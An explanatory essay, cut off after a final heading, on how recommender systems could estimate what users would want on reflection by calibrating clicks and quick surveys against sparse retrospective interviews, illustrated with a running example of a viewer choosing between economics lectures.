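# Estimating what users would want on reflection by combining behaviour, questions, surveys and interviews

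## The problem and the basic method

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees, out of a very large number, on a video app, a social network or an online shop. Most learn from what people do on the platform, but what people do in a hurry is not always what they would choose after some thought. Suppose Ruth wants to understand why prices have gone up, and a video app shows her two lectures. One, "The Real Reason Prices Never Come Down", runs for twelve minutes. The other is a forty-minute recording from a university economics course. Ruth clicks the short one and watches it to the end. If she had spent five minutes checking, she would have found that the speaker sells gold coins and gives no source for his main figures, and she would have picked the university lecture.

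The app has now recorded a click and a complete viewing, but not the five minutes of checking, which never happened. One definition of a person's considered preference is what they would want with adequate information, time to think and enough self-control. By that definition, Ruth's considered preference was for the other lecture. Her click is a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of one that is too expensive or too slow to measure.

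One way to narrow the gap is to gather easy-to-collect signals from everyone, get much better evidence from a few people, and use the data from those few to learn how to interpret everyone else's signals. The method has no settled name, and several lines of research have produced versions of it.

### How a recommender ranks

X (2026) has published the code behind its main feed, and the core of it fits on one line. For each candidate post, a model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking the post, reposting it, lingering on it and blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum:

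score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software adjusts the scores somewhat, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts and shows the highest-scoring ones. All fifteen entries are things a user might do in the app, and none is a user's answer about whether the post was worth reading.

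Suppose the app predicts a 30% chance that Ruth clicks the short lecture and a 10% chance that she clicks the university one. If only clicks count, the short lecture scores three times as high. Suppose also that, after checking, 20% of people like Ruth who clicked the short lecture would stand by their choice, compared with 80% for the university one. The chance that she clicks *and* stands by it is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% for the short lecture and 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% for the university one, so the university lecture ranks first. The app can easily predict clicks because it sees millions of them, but estimating how often people would stand by their choices is hard.

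Platforms have long known that clicks are a misleading measure of what users want. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) reports YouTube noticed in 2011 that people who wanted footage of a tennis match kept clicking on videos of fans talking about it. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was a better proxy for what users wanted, but it would not have helped Ruth, who watched the wrong lecture to the end.

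Her case is a small instance of the AI alignment problem. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes this as the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of whoever it acts for. A system trained on quick judgments learns to satisfy them, even if nobody intends it to. A ranker picks a handful of items out of thousands, and the top of a list sorted by predicted clicks will hold more than its share of items whose clicks overstate their worth. Better click prediction doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because the system then finds such items more reliably.

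How much harm follows is a separate question, and the answer is less clear. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, linked recommenders to damaged relationships and political radicalisation, but since 2021 it has carried a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative". The argument from Ruth's case doesn't depend on these harms, because the app was supposed to find what she wanted and found something else.

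### Why a platform cannot just ask

Asking people for a careful judgment of everything they see would take too much time. According to YouTube's press page, users upload an average of more than 20 million videos a day, and Shorts, its short-video format, alone gets more than 200 billion daily views. One minute of thought about each Shorts view would take about 3.3 billion hours a day, a full working day for some 400 million people.

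Sampling makes the work manageable. One view in a million is still 200,000 judgments a day, and at a minute each they would occupy about 420 people for eight hours. Facebook has run an operation not far from that size. In the mid-2010s it paid panelists to go through their own feeds and answer eight questions about each story. According to MarTech's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*, the panel began with 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, and grew to 600 across the United States, each working four hours a day, for a daily total of 2,400 hours. Facebook later extended the panel to other countries.

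A minute is still not much time. Ruth needed five to find out about the gold coins, and some questions, such as whether she wants to spend her evenings on economics at all, would take much longer. So there is no single right amount of care to ask for. An operator can collect many shallow answers or a few deep ones, and it is sensible to collect some of each and connect them.

### The cascade, step by step

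A *stage* is a way of collecting evidence about a preference, with its own cost per answer and accuracy. A *cascade* is a series of stages ordered from cheap to expensive, in which the operator trains or corrects each stage to predict the next stage's answers.

Ruth's app might log behavioural signals (clicks, shares and time spent watching) from all users. It would ask some of them a follow-up question, such as whether the lecture Ruth just closed explained what she wanted to know. A smaller number would get a survey a few days later that names the lecture and asks whether it was worth the time, and why. This kind of delayed judgment is called a retrospective endorsement. Very few users would be interviewed. In an interview, Ruth would see both lectures side by side, get help looking up the speakers, and work out which lecture she would have wanted the app to put first.

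| Stage | Who answers | What it looks like for Ruth | Rough time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Everyone | She clicks the short lecture and watches it all | None beyond normal use |
| Follow-up question | Some users | "Did this explain what you wanted to know?" | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Survey | Fewer | A rating and a reason, some days later | 30 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Interview | Very few | Both lectures compared, with time to check | 30 to 60 minutes |

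The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and will vary with the design, but an interview takes a person several hundred times as long as a tap on the screen. The interviewer also has to be paid.

The remaining step carries what the rare answers teach back to everyone. Leave out the follow-up question to keep the notation short, and write *x* for everything the app has on record about a user and an item, *s* for the user's survey answer and *v* for the verdict in an interview. The operator fits two models:

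- *f*, which predicts *s* from *x*, using the people who answered the survey;
- *g*, which predicts *v* from *x* and *s* together, using the people who did both the survey and the interview.

For a user who hasn't been asked anything, the app computes *f*(*x*), a guess at the survey answer, and uses *g* to turn that into a guess at the verdict. (A more careful version averages over the answers the user might have given.) The app then uses the predicted verdict in the ranking formula, alongside the predicted clicks or in place of them. The operator needs some people who have answered at both stages to fit *g*. It must choose them at random, or at least know how they were selected, because people who agree to an hour's interview about their viewing habits are unlikely to be typical.

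Suppose we interview forty people who gave top marks to lectures with sensational titles, and after checking, only twelve (30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points) stand by their rating. Forty interviews are enough to show that top marks for this kind of lecture mean much less than they seem to, though not to settle whether any particular lecture is good. The model can then give these ratings less weight for every user, including Ruth, who was never interviewed.

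Predicting how users would answer survey questions is ordinary industrial practice. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, trains a model on some of the replies to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the rest to check the predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, the app surveys users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, asking them to rate from one to five how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta uses the answers to train a small extra layer that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs and outputs the probability that a given user is satisfied with a given video.

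Meta had previously inferred interests by rules of thumb. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new layer, that figure rose to 63.2%, and the share of true matches that the system found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. This is good evidence that a system can learn something from a sparse survey that it had not learned from behavioural data read in the usual way. It is weaker evidence about considered preferences, since the results are measured against the survey itself. Ruth, asked in the feed straight after twelve entertaining minutes and before she had checked anything, would probably have given the short lecture a five. A cascade that stops at the in-feed survey keeps that mistake, which the upper stages are meant to catch.

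### Three proposals

Paul Christiano's *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016) gives the clearest early statement of the method, applied to forum comments. A trusted moderator can keep a discussion good but doesn't have time to read all of it. Votes from the crowd are easy to collect, but they reward whatever the crowd likes. Christiano proposed "virtual moderation", in which the moderator judges a limited number of comments and a machine learning model learns to predict those judgments. The forum then shows or hides the remaining comments based on what the model predicts the moderator would have done.

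In machine learning terms, the votes are *features* (the inputs) and the moderator's judgment is the *label* (the thing to predict), so the moderator sets the standard rather than the crowd. Suppose one member upvotes every joke, and the moderator usually hides jokes. In a simple count, that member's vote pushes a comment up like anyone else's. In virtual moderation, the model learns that an upvote from this member is poor evidence of quality, perhaps even evidence against it, and weighs it accordingly. The crowd still does nearly all the reading, and without its votes the model would have nothing to base its predictions on.

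The scheme can also be manipulated. An attacker could post comments that the moderator is sure to hide and have fake accounts vote on them in a fixed pattern, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with hiding. The fake accounts could then use the same pattern to get any comment the attacker disliked hidden. Learning theory offers a partial defence, since a suitable algorithm's predictions over a long run of comments will be nearly as good as if the model had ignored the fake accounts from the start. However, virtual moderation still gives attackers a new reason to post junk comments, and this guarantee does not prevent them from doing so.

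Six days after Christiano's post, Wei Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) suggested letting members bet on the moderator's decisions and having the moderator read the comments on which the predictions disagreed most. This is an example of escalation, which means passing a case to a stage that takes more work because the easier one is too uncertain. *Venire* (2024), a later system for Reddit, works on a related principle. It uses moderation logs to predict how each member of a moderating team would rule on a case, so that the team can hold panel votes only on the cases likely to divide them, because voting on every case would be far too much work.

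Christiano also expected that forums could eventually give each reader a personal view of the discussion, fitted to that reader's preferences. Virtual moderation then becomes a recommender system. Ruth, after checking, takes the moderator's role, clicks and star ratings serve as the votes, and the structure stays the same. Labels are harder to get, because a forum can simply ask its moderator, whereas Ruth has no considered judgment until somebody helps her form it.

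Four years later, Stray and his co-authors were concerned with that label. They had looked at how large platforms repair their recommenders and found that each time, staff notice a problem such as clickbait, collect human-labelled examples of it, train a classifier, and adjust the ranking. They objected that this process is always reactive and deals only with problems that system designers happen to notice. A repair can also cause a new problem. For example, switching from clicks to time spent reduces clickbait but perhaps increases addiction.

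One of their alternatives was to design around "informed, deliberative judgment". They cited arguments from political philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment that such judgments are better than immediate ones, and research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed afterwards. They suggested a monthly review in which the platform shows a user a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, asks the user to spend some time reflecting on it, and then asks how happy the user is with it or how well it fits the user's goals.

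This would be a much better label than a click, though much less specific. If Ruth looks back on March and gives it two out of five, her rating covers several hundred videos and doesn't show which of them she regrets. The paper leaves open how to get from a rating of a month to a decision about one lecture. A cascade is one way to do this, since it can use ratings of single items as an intermediate step.

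Forethought, a research organisation, put those pieces together in a single outline. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a feed that people would enjoy in the moment and still be glad of weeks later. Behind it is a model of each user's preferences with several sources of data, which are meant to balance each other so that the system does not chase any one of them too far. They include:

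- what the user is naturally drawn to;
- ratings, given a few days later, of which items were worthwhile;
- which items led on to others that the user valued, and which led to things that felt empty;
- when the user was glad to have done something else, such as taking a walk;
- occasional longer interviews, to draw out more reflective views and calibrate the rest.

Forethought's main technical claim is that individual users may not need to supply many reviews, provided that occasional "deep dives" ground the models that predict endorsement from more readily available data. It offers no experimental evidence and calls the piece a rough research note. Whether the claim holds depends on how far the gap between quick and considered judgments follows patterns that people share. If most viewers who fall for sensational economics lectures would change their minds on checking, a few dozen interviews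 would help a lot in predicting what other viewers would endorse, but if everyone's second thoughts are different, the app can learn little about Ruth from interviewing other people. A 2018 experiment on fast and slow judgments tested a version of this question directly.

Forethought also points out that getting started is a problem, because a good system needs plenty of data about what users want in the long term, and collecting that data may itself require a good system. One of its answers is to begin with people who want such a product badly enough to put up with clumsy data collection. That would get the first interviews done, but people unhappy enough with their feeds to volunteer may want different things on reflection from those who are not, who probably include Ruth, who opens the app in the evening to unwind.

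## Choosing what to measure as the user's considered preference

Before anyone interviews those first volunteers, the designer has to decide what the interviews should find out. Each stage of a cascade is trained to predict the results of the stage above it, but the interviews are the top stage, so there is no higher stage to correct them. If the interviewer asks the wrong question, the surveys, the follow-up questions and finally the ranking will all be used to predict answers to that question. More data will make those predictions more accurate without correcting the mistake.

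Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, contrast considered preference with revealed preference, which is what people choose from the options they happen to notice. Their definition of considered preference requires information, self-control and a wider range of options. An interviewer still has to decide how much information is adequate, which other options to show Ruth, and whether to ask her before she watches, straight afterwards or a month later. There are at least four serious ways to make these decisions, and they sometimes lead to different videos.

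### Four candidate targets

Retrospective endorsement, the judgment Ruth gives some days or weeks after watching, is the most concrete option. Stray and colleagues note that parts of the tech industry already use a version of this called "the regret test". Ruth answers about something she has experienced, so nobody has to guess what a better-informed Ruth would say. Such answers also reveal differences that total viewing time would miss. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they regretted a session on their phone. Viewing algorithmically recommended content was associated with higher regret, while participants described active communication with other people as meaningful. But Ruth can judge only by what she knows, so if she never finds out about the gold coins, she may still be pleased with the short lecture a month later.

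The app could instead ask Ruth in advance what she would ideally like to watch. Her answer may reflect a second-order preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. For example, she may be drawn to sensational videos but wish she weren't. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a system cannot infer second-order preferences from behaviour, so it almost has to ask. *Bonsai* (2025) describes one way to do this, by building feeds from goals that users write in plain language. A single sentence from the user can then guide the ranking of thousands of videos. But Ruth would write that sentence before seeing any of the videos, and stating a goal is easier than following it. On Sunday she might ask for forty-minute lectures that she won't want to watch on Thursday.

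A stricter standard is the choice Ruth would make with full information and complete self-control. This is probably closest to what people mean by "what she really wants", because it rules out mistakes caused by ignorance or impulse. But nobody can observe that choice, and taken literally, the standard fails for anything people watch to learn. A fully informed Ruth would already know everything in both lectures and have no reason to watch either. One way to avoid this is to use what the fully informed Ruth would advise the actual Ruth to watch, but nobody can observe that advice either.

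Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose a target that stays nearer to what a person could manage. They borrow the term *reflective equilibrium* from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgments, and extend it to everyday decisions. In their sense, a decision is at reflective equilibrium if it is the best one the person could make at that moment, given the information they could feasibly have had and careful thought about it. Write *X* for the person's preferences and circumstances, *D*(*X*) for the choice they make, and *D*\*(*X*) for the choice they would make at reflective equilibrium. The mistake is then:

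ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

Different policies rest on different assumptions about ε. Someone who would leave people's choices alone assumes it is close to zero. Someone who changes a default so that more people save for retirement assumes everyone errs in the same direction. A conventional recommender shows people what similar people chose, which relies on the mistakes of similar people averaging out. Ruth's case shows how this can fail. Suppose 70 of every 100 people like her pick the short lecture, but only 40 would still pick it after checking. Collecting a million more clicks would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 40%.

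A choice can be in reflective equilibrium without Ruth doing the reflecting herself, so long as it is what she would have picked if she had. A cascade depends on this, because most of its users will never be interviewed. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, sees a drawback, which is that people tend to value an outcome more, and regret it less, when they feel that the decision was theirs. Ruth might therefore be less pleased with a correct prediction of her verdict than if she had reached the same verdict herself.

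*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) stages an argument among the executives of an imaginary tech company, one of whom proposes another candidate, the judgments of similar users with more experience of life. A cascade also draws on other people's verdicts, but only as evidence about Ruth. If an interviewer asked her and she disagreed with all of them, the cascade would use her answer.

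### An evening on which the targets disagree

Suppose Ruth told the app on Sunday that she would ideally like to follow a university economics course. On Thursday she opens the app at ten in the evening, tired after work. Four videos are available, and each target ranks a different one first.

| Target | Video to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective endorsement | A new twelve-minute talk by the gold-coin seller | She would enjoy it, never check it, and still think well of it two weeks later |
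| Ideal preference stated in advance | The next forty-minute university lecture | She asked for this on Sunday |
| Full information and self-control | A fifteen-minute explainer from a new channel | It is accurate and easy to follow when tired, while the university lecture needs algebra she has forgotten |
| Reflective equilibrium | A cookery programme | A quick check rules out the gold-coin seller, the lecture is too long for tonight, and nobody can yet tell whether the new channel is any good |

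The gold-coin talk looks like the worst of these answers, because Ruth would reject it if she learned one easily available fact. The university lecture may be right for Saturday morning, but a general ideal is a poor guide to what someone wants on a particular evening. The choice between the explainer and the cookery programme depends on whether to count information that nobody had on Thursday.

Ludwig and colleagues exclude such information by definition. In their view, a good decision remains good even if later events change its pros and cons or the person's tastes change. Nagaraj finds this too extreme. He asks whether welfare should rest on a person's endorsement at the time or on their reappraisal years later, and imagines a seventy-year-old who endorsed their choices on reflection when they made them but no longer does. Nagaraj thinks his family's first car, a Maruti, was a good choice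 because they would have chosen it again after living with it.

A recommender's operator should leave out what nobody could have known at the time when judging whether Thursday's ranking was reasonable, but should include what people have since learned about the new channel when training next week's ranking. Since a cascade exists mainly to train rankings, a sensible default is to combine the delay of retrospective endorsement with the fact-checking of reflective equilibrium. The interviewer waits a few days, shows Ruth the four videos, helps her look up who made them, and asks which one she would have wanted first that evening. This only approximates the fully informed choice, but an interviewer can carry it out.

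### An experiment on ideal preferences

The best experimental evidence on any of these targets concerns ideal preferences. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) began by building a small recommender. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked how likely each person was to read each article now or save it for later. They also asked, on a 100-point scale, how much the person *actually* wanted to read the article and how much they would *ideally* want to.

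The researchers then picked ten articles based on the size of the gap between the two ratings. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict both ratings of these ten from a person's reading intentions for the other 42. This is a small cascade because it uses a quick answer that everyone gave to predict a more reflective answer that only the first group gave.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants went through the 42 posts, and the software recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each of them. A random draw determined whether this was the article the model predicted the person would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or one picked at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Whatever they had chosen, everyone then read the recommended article,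 so that the later answers would not come only from people who had found it appealing.

Because the two models often selected the same article, the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people in the "actual" and "ideal" groups for whom they selected different ones. All figures except the first measure and the payment are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
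|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and ten of the researchers' eleven preregistered predictions were correct. They had also expected people in the "actual" group to be more likely to read similar articles in future, but found no such difference. Their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations for feeling better off after reading, and about 0.26 in the other direction for enjoyment. The gap was only about 0.09 for using the service again, which is probably the outcome a platform would care about most.

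People notice when a recommender targets their ideals, and on most measures they approve, even though they click less and have less fun. The models had this effect despite being crude, with an average error of about 25 points out of 100. In the training data, choosing an article for each person instead of giving everyone the highest-rated one raised actual-preference ratings by 6.6 points but ideal-preference ratings by only 3.2. This may be because people's ideals are more alike than their temptations, which would help a method that generalises from a few people to many. But ideals may also just be harder to predict.

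The study is weaker evidence about what people would want after careful thought. Each participant read one article and reacted immediately, without a fortnight to reconsider, and no money changed hands. The researchers had also chosen articles on which actual and ideal preferences differed. Even so, the two models picked the same article for about half of the training sample, so the benefit in an ordinary feed could be much smaller. Ideal preferences also help with temptation much more than with ignorance. Ruth might well say she would ideally want to watch "The Real Reason Prices Never Come Down", judging only by its title.

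There seems to be no direct replication. Related work on Twitter supports the premise, but not the remedy. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users only slightly preferred the tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected to those in a reverse-chronological timeline, and that they preferred the chronological timeline's political tweets to the algorithm's. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

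### Preferences that form during questioning

A good deal of psychological evidence, reviewed by Kanwal and Tran (2026) in *Constructive Alignment*, suggests that people often form preferences while they answer questions about them. Ruth may therefore have no existing preference to discover. People view a medical treatment more favourably if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate, though the probabilities are identical. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Choosing something can make a person value it more, especially if they had no firm view beforehand, and Ruth has no firm view about most of the videos in her feed.

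Economists and philosophers have a parallel dispute about *preference purification*, the attempt to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of mistakes from their behaviour. Critics say this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us. Thoma (*The precision fallacy*, 2026) adds that people's attitudes are often fuzzy, so trying to purify them into precise preferences is futile. Beck (*The Econ within or the Econ above?*, 2022) defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well they reason. On that approach, we don't have to assume that Ruth has a perfectly rational agent inside her. Her click conflicts with some of her aims and beliefs, and her purified preference is what remains once those conflicts are resolved.

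A cascade only needs a procedure that gives much the same answer when someone repeats it, whether the procedure finds the preference or helps to form it. The operator can check this by randomly assigning similar users to two versions of the interview that differ only in something irrelevant, such as which lecture comes first. If 72 of 100 users favour the university lecture in one version and 68 of 100 in the other, there is something stable to predict. If the figures are 75 and 40, the order of the lectures is producing much of the result, which makes it unsuitable for training a model.

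Ludwig and colleagues suggest a similar check for reflective equilibrium. In a small random sample, the operator gives users more information, suggestions and ways of framing the decision. If a user's choice stays the same, the operator treats it as closer to equilibrium. They call the method imperfect, and Ruth's case shows one reason. She would keep choosing the short lecture however the question was reworded, until somebody mentioned the gold coins, so the check has to include the facts most likely to change her mind. Nagaraj's complaint also applies, since a user who keeps a choice for an hour may still change it within a year.

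Consistent answers are not enough either, because an interviewer who always praises universities will get very consistent answers. But interviewers who stay silent will get shallow answers, since people may have no view on a feature until somebody raises it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests how AI shopping assistants handle this problem. Its simulated users form an opinion about a product feature only when the assistant does something that brings it up, and after that they never forget it or change their minds. Real people do forget and change their minds, but even with these easier users, leading language models failed to help them develop their preferences.

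The objection therefore limits what an operator can claim, but it doesn't invalidate the method. The verdict is what Ruth concludes under stated conditions, and she might have concluded something else under different ones. If she ends the interview with no real preference, the interviewer should record a tie, since pressing her for a winner would only add noise. Questions, like recommendations, can shape what people want, so whoever writes the questions has some power over the answers.

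### Hindsight and wanting to look good

Later judgments have problems too. An ethicist in Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue points out that a person who regrets one choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and that a person without regrets may not know what they missed. People can also express regret without making the sacrifice the alternative required. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. They may well be right, but they can now wish this without having to cancel any holidays to save the money. Asking for a comparison helps, because Ruth then has to say what she would have watched instead and accept its drawbacks.

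Luck is another source of error. If Ruth watches a guide to a mountain walk and sprains her ankle on the way up, she may decide that the video was a waste of time. This seriously distorts a single decision, but it has less effect on a model trained on thousands of viewers, because very few of them will have sprained an ankle and the bad luck mostly averages out. It does not average out when it affects everybody, for instance if a storm closes the path for the whole summer.

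The wish to look good is harder to deal with, because it biases most people's answers in the same direction. Ruth may tell an interviewer that she prefers the university lecture only because it sounds more respectable. Khambatta and colleagues' results could have the same problem. In their main sample, the ideal-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Someone who feels they ought to read about personal finance may say that they ideally want to, and later that it left them better off, even if neither answer is quite true.

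Stated preferences can also reflect what a person thinks is proper for everyone rather than what they want for themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied young adults and concluded that curating a feed involves judging what should be visible and appropriate in a shared space. Such judgments deserve consideration, but they are different from what a person would like to watch.

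Operators can reduce these pressures but not remove them. They can collect answers in private, ask Ruth about a particular evening rather than the sort of person she hopes to be, and include plainly entertaining videos among the options. They can also ask her to set up her feed for the coming week and keep it, so that an answer meant to sound virtuous may leave her with a feed she doesn't enjoy. The interviewer shouldn't assume that the more earnest choice is the more considered one, because a tired person who thinks it over may still want the cookery programme.

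### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a recommender

Researchers usually describe a recommender as estimating what users prefer and then finding good items for them. This treats the satisfaction of preferences as the measure of how well people's lives go, a justification that Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it alludes vaguely to old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. They therefore doubt that recommenders have any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

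Part of this is an objection to relying on clicks, which a cascade answers at least in outline. An operator who writes down the target and measures how far behaviour departs from it has an explicit account of how choice relates to preference. Relating preference to welfare is harder. Some philosophers hold that a good life consists in pleasant experiences, or in things that are worthwhile whether or not anyone wants them. On either view, Ruth could get exactly what she would want on reflection and be no better off.

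There are two plausible replies. One is that considered preferences are good evidence about welfare, even if they are not what welfare consists of. Ruth knows more about her evenings than the app's operator does, and an interview corrects some of her more obvious mistakes. The other is that the app chooses for Ruth thousands of times a year, and anyone who chooses for another adult should ordinarily follow that person's own judgment where possible. The second reply doesn't depend on a claim about welfare and seems easier to defend, but it justifies less. It gives the operator a reason to prefer Ruth's considered choice to her click, but not to claim that the feed is good for her.

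Neither reply addresses how a feed affects other people. As Lazar and colleagues point out, someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate but never be given a button to express this. And if a user would still want angry political videos on reflection, the operator would have to decide how far to serve that preference. Khosrowi and Beck themselves want to repair the foundations, and they sketch a research programme to do it. Until that research is complete, an operator can at least state exactly what it is measuring.

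### Writing the target down

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had built models to predict answers to surveys about single items, and that at least one model at each platform was correlated with long-term retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. Not every survey showed this, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how the platform defined retention. Two teams that both say they measure "what users value" may therefore be measuring quite different things, so the designer should be able to specify what will be measured before the first interview.

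Anyone writing a question to measure a user's considered preference has to decide whether the user will judge one item, a choice between items, a session or a month. They also have to decide which alternatives the user sees and who picks them. The question can ask what the user enjoyed, what they are glad of, or what they would have wanted the app to do, and it may or may not let them answer "no real difference" or "I don't know".

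How long after the event is the user asked, and why was that delay chosen? May the user draw on things that nobody could have known at the time? Will a few users answer again months later, to show whether the verdicts last?

Defining a user's considered preference requires specifying the conditions under which the user judges. These include which facts the user receives and who checks them, how much time and help the user gets, and who sees the answer. The definition must also state whether the user should judge as they were that evening, tired and short of time, or as they are now. Finally, it must state which irrelevant details the interviewer will vary and how large a change in the answers would disqualify the procedure.

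For Ruth's app, a first version might read: "Think back to Thursday at ten, when you were tired. Now that you have looked into these four videos, which would you have wanted the app to put first, or does it make no real difference?" Ruth gets the question after five days. She has twenty minutes, the four videos in random order, and a researcher who helps her look up the people behind them but gives no opinion. She may use anything she has learned since Thursday, and she answers in private. One participant in ten gets the same question again after three months.

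## Using behaviour and one-tap feedback

Only a handful of people will ever do a twenty-minute interview. For nearly everyone else, Ruth's app has to rely on which videos they click, how long they watch, and the occasional tap on a button. These signals make up the bottom stage of the cascade, and some take users much more thought than others.

### What each signal costs and reveals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) grades signals on four scales: whether the user's state of mind is impulsive or deliberative, how much effort the signal takes, whether the user states a preference or the platform infers it, and how many different things the signal could mean. The table lists six common signals, ordered roughly from impulsive to deliberative. The institute doesn't place clicks on that scale, but they belong at the impulsive end because Ruth has seen only a title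 and a picture when she clicks.

| Signal | What it costs Ruth | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Under a second | The title or picture attracted her | The title was misleading |
| Like | One tap | She approves of the video | She likes the person who made it, or wants to find it again |
| Share | A tap or two, and perhaps some reputation | She thinks others should see it | She is mocking it, or hasn't watched it |
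| Watch time | The minutes themselves | It held her attention | The next video started by itself, or the speaker was slow to get to the point |
| Save | One tap, and a plan to come back | She expects it to be worth her time | She likes the idea of watching it but never will |
| "Show me less" | A tap or two, and fewer such videos later | She doesn't want this in her feed | She likes such videos but has seen too many |

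People often like or share a post without looking at it first. The institute's examples of impulsive behaviour include liking a video without watching most of it and resharing a link without opening it. Creators also ask their followers for likes because they believe likes help their ranking.

Watch time is harder to classify. The institute lists long watch time as deliberative, but it also gives long scrolling through a feed as an example of acting impulsively. Both can be right, because a user who spends forty minutes on one university lecture probably chose to, while a user who spends forty minutes on eighty short clips may not have. An app should therefore record watch time for each video as well as for the session.

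### When more use can mean less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously loves the chips, or move it out of reach because the guest would be grateful. The host can't tell which is right just by watching the guest eat.

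Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another one, in which case the user watches on without thinking about it. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The time spent on each video would have been worth *W* somewhere else. The expected number of videos in a session is then:

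1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected net value to the reflective self is:

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers those they watched after they had had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the net value would be negative.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. Ruth wants five videos on average, each worth one unit more to her than doing something else. The app then increases its videos' moreishness and changes nothing else.

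| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None (she would have watched 14) | 0 (it would have been −4) |

An operator who sees only the middle column would think the app was getting better until the day Ruth deleted it. Her longest sessions come just before she leaves, when the app is worth nothing to her. If the app had instead improved its videos so that Ruth wanted eight of them (*q* = 0.875 and *p* = 0), she would also have watched eight, but the net value would have been 8 instead of 2. The operator can't tell these two cases apart from session length alone.

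Moreishness isn't always bad, because people sometimes enjoy what tempts them. If the value of each video rises with moreishness, say *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, Ruth's net value rises from 5 to 6 as *p* rises to 0.5, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content that maximises use differs from the content that maximises value, it is either more moreish or keeps the user interested for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising use is a reasonable policy.

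The paper suggests that operators find out which situation they are in by asking some users how satisfied they were with a session and comparing the answers with the session's length. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

This model is theoretical and has not been fitted to a real platform here. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and that this self can estimate what a typical session will be worth. It also deals only with temptation, and a less tempting app would not have corrected Ruth's mistake about the gold-coin seller.

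### Inferring value from one trusted signal

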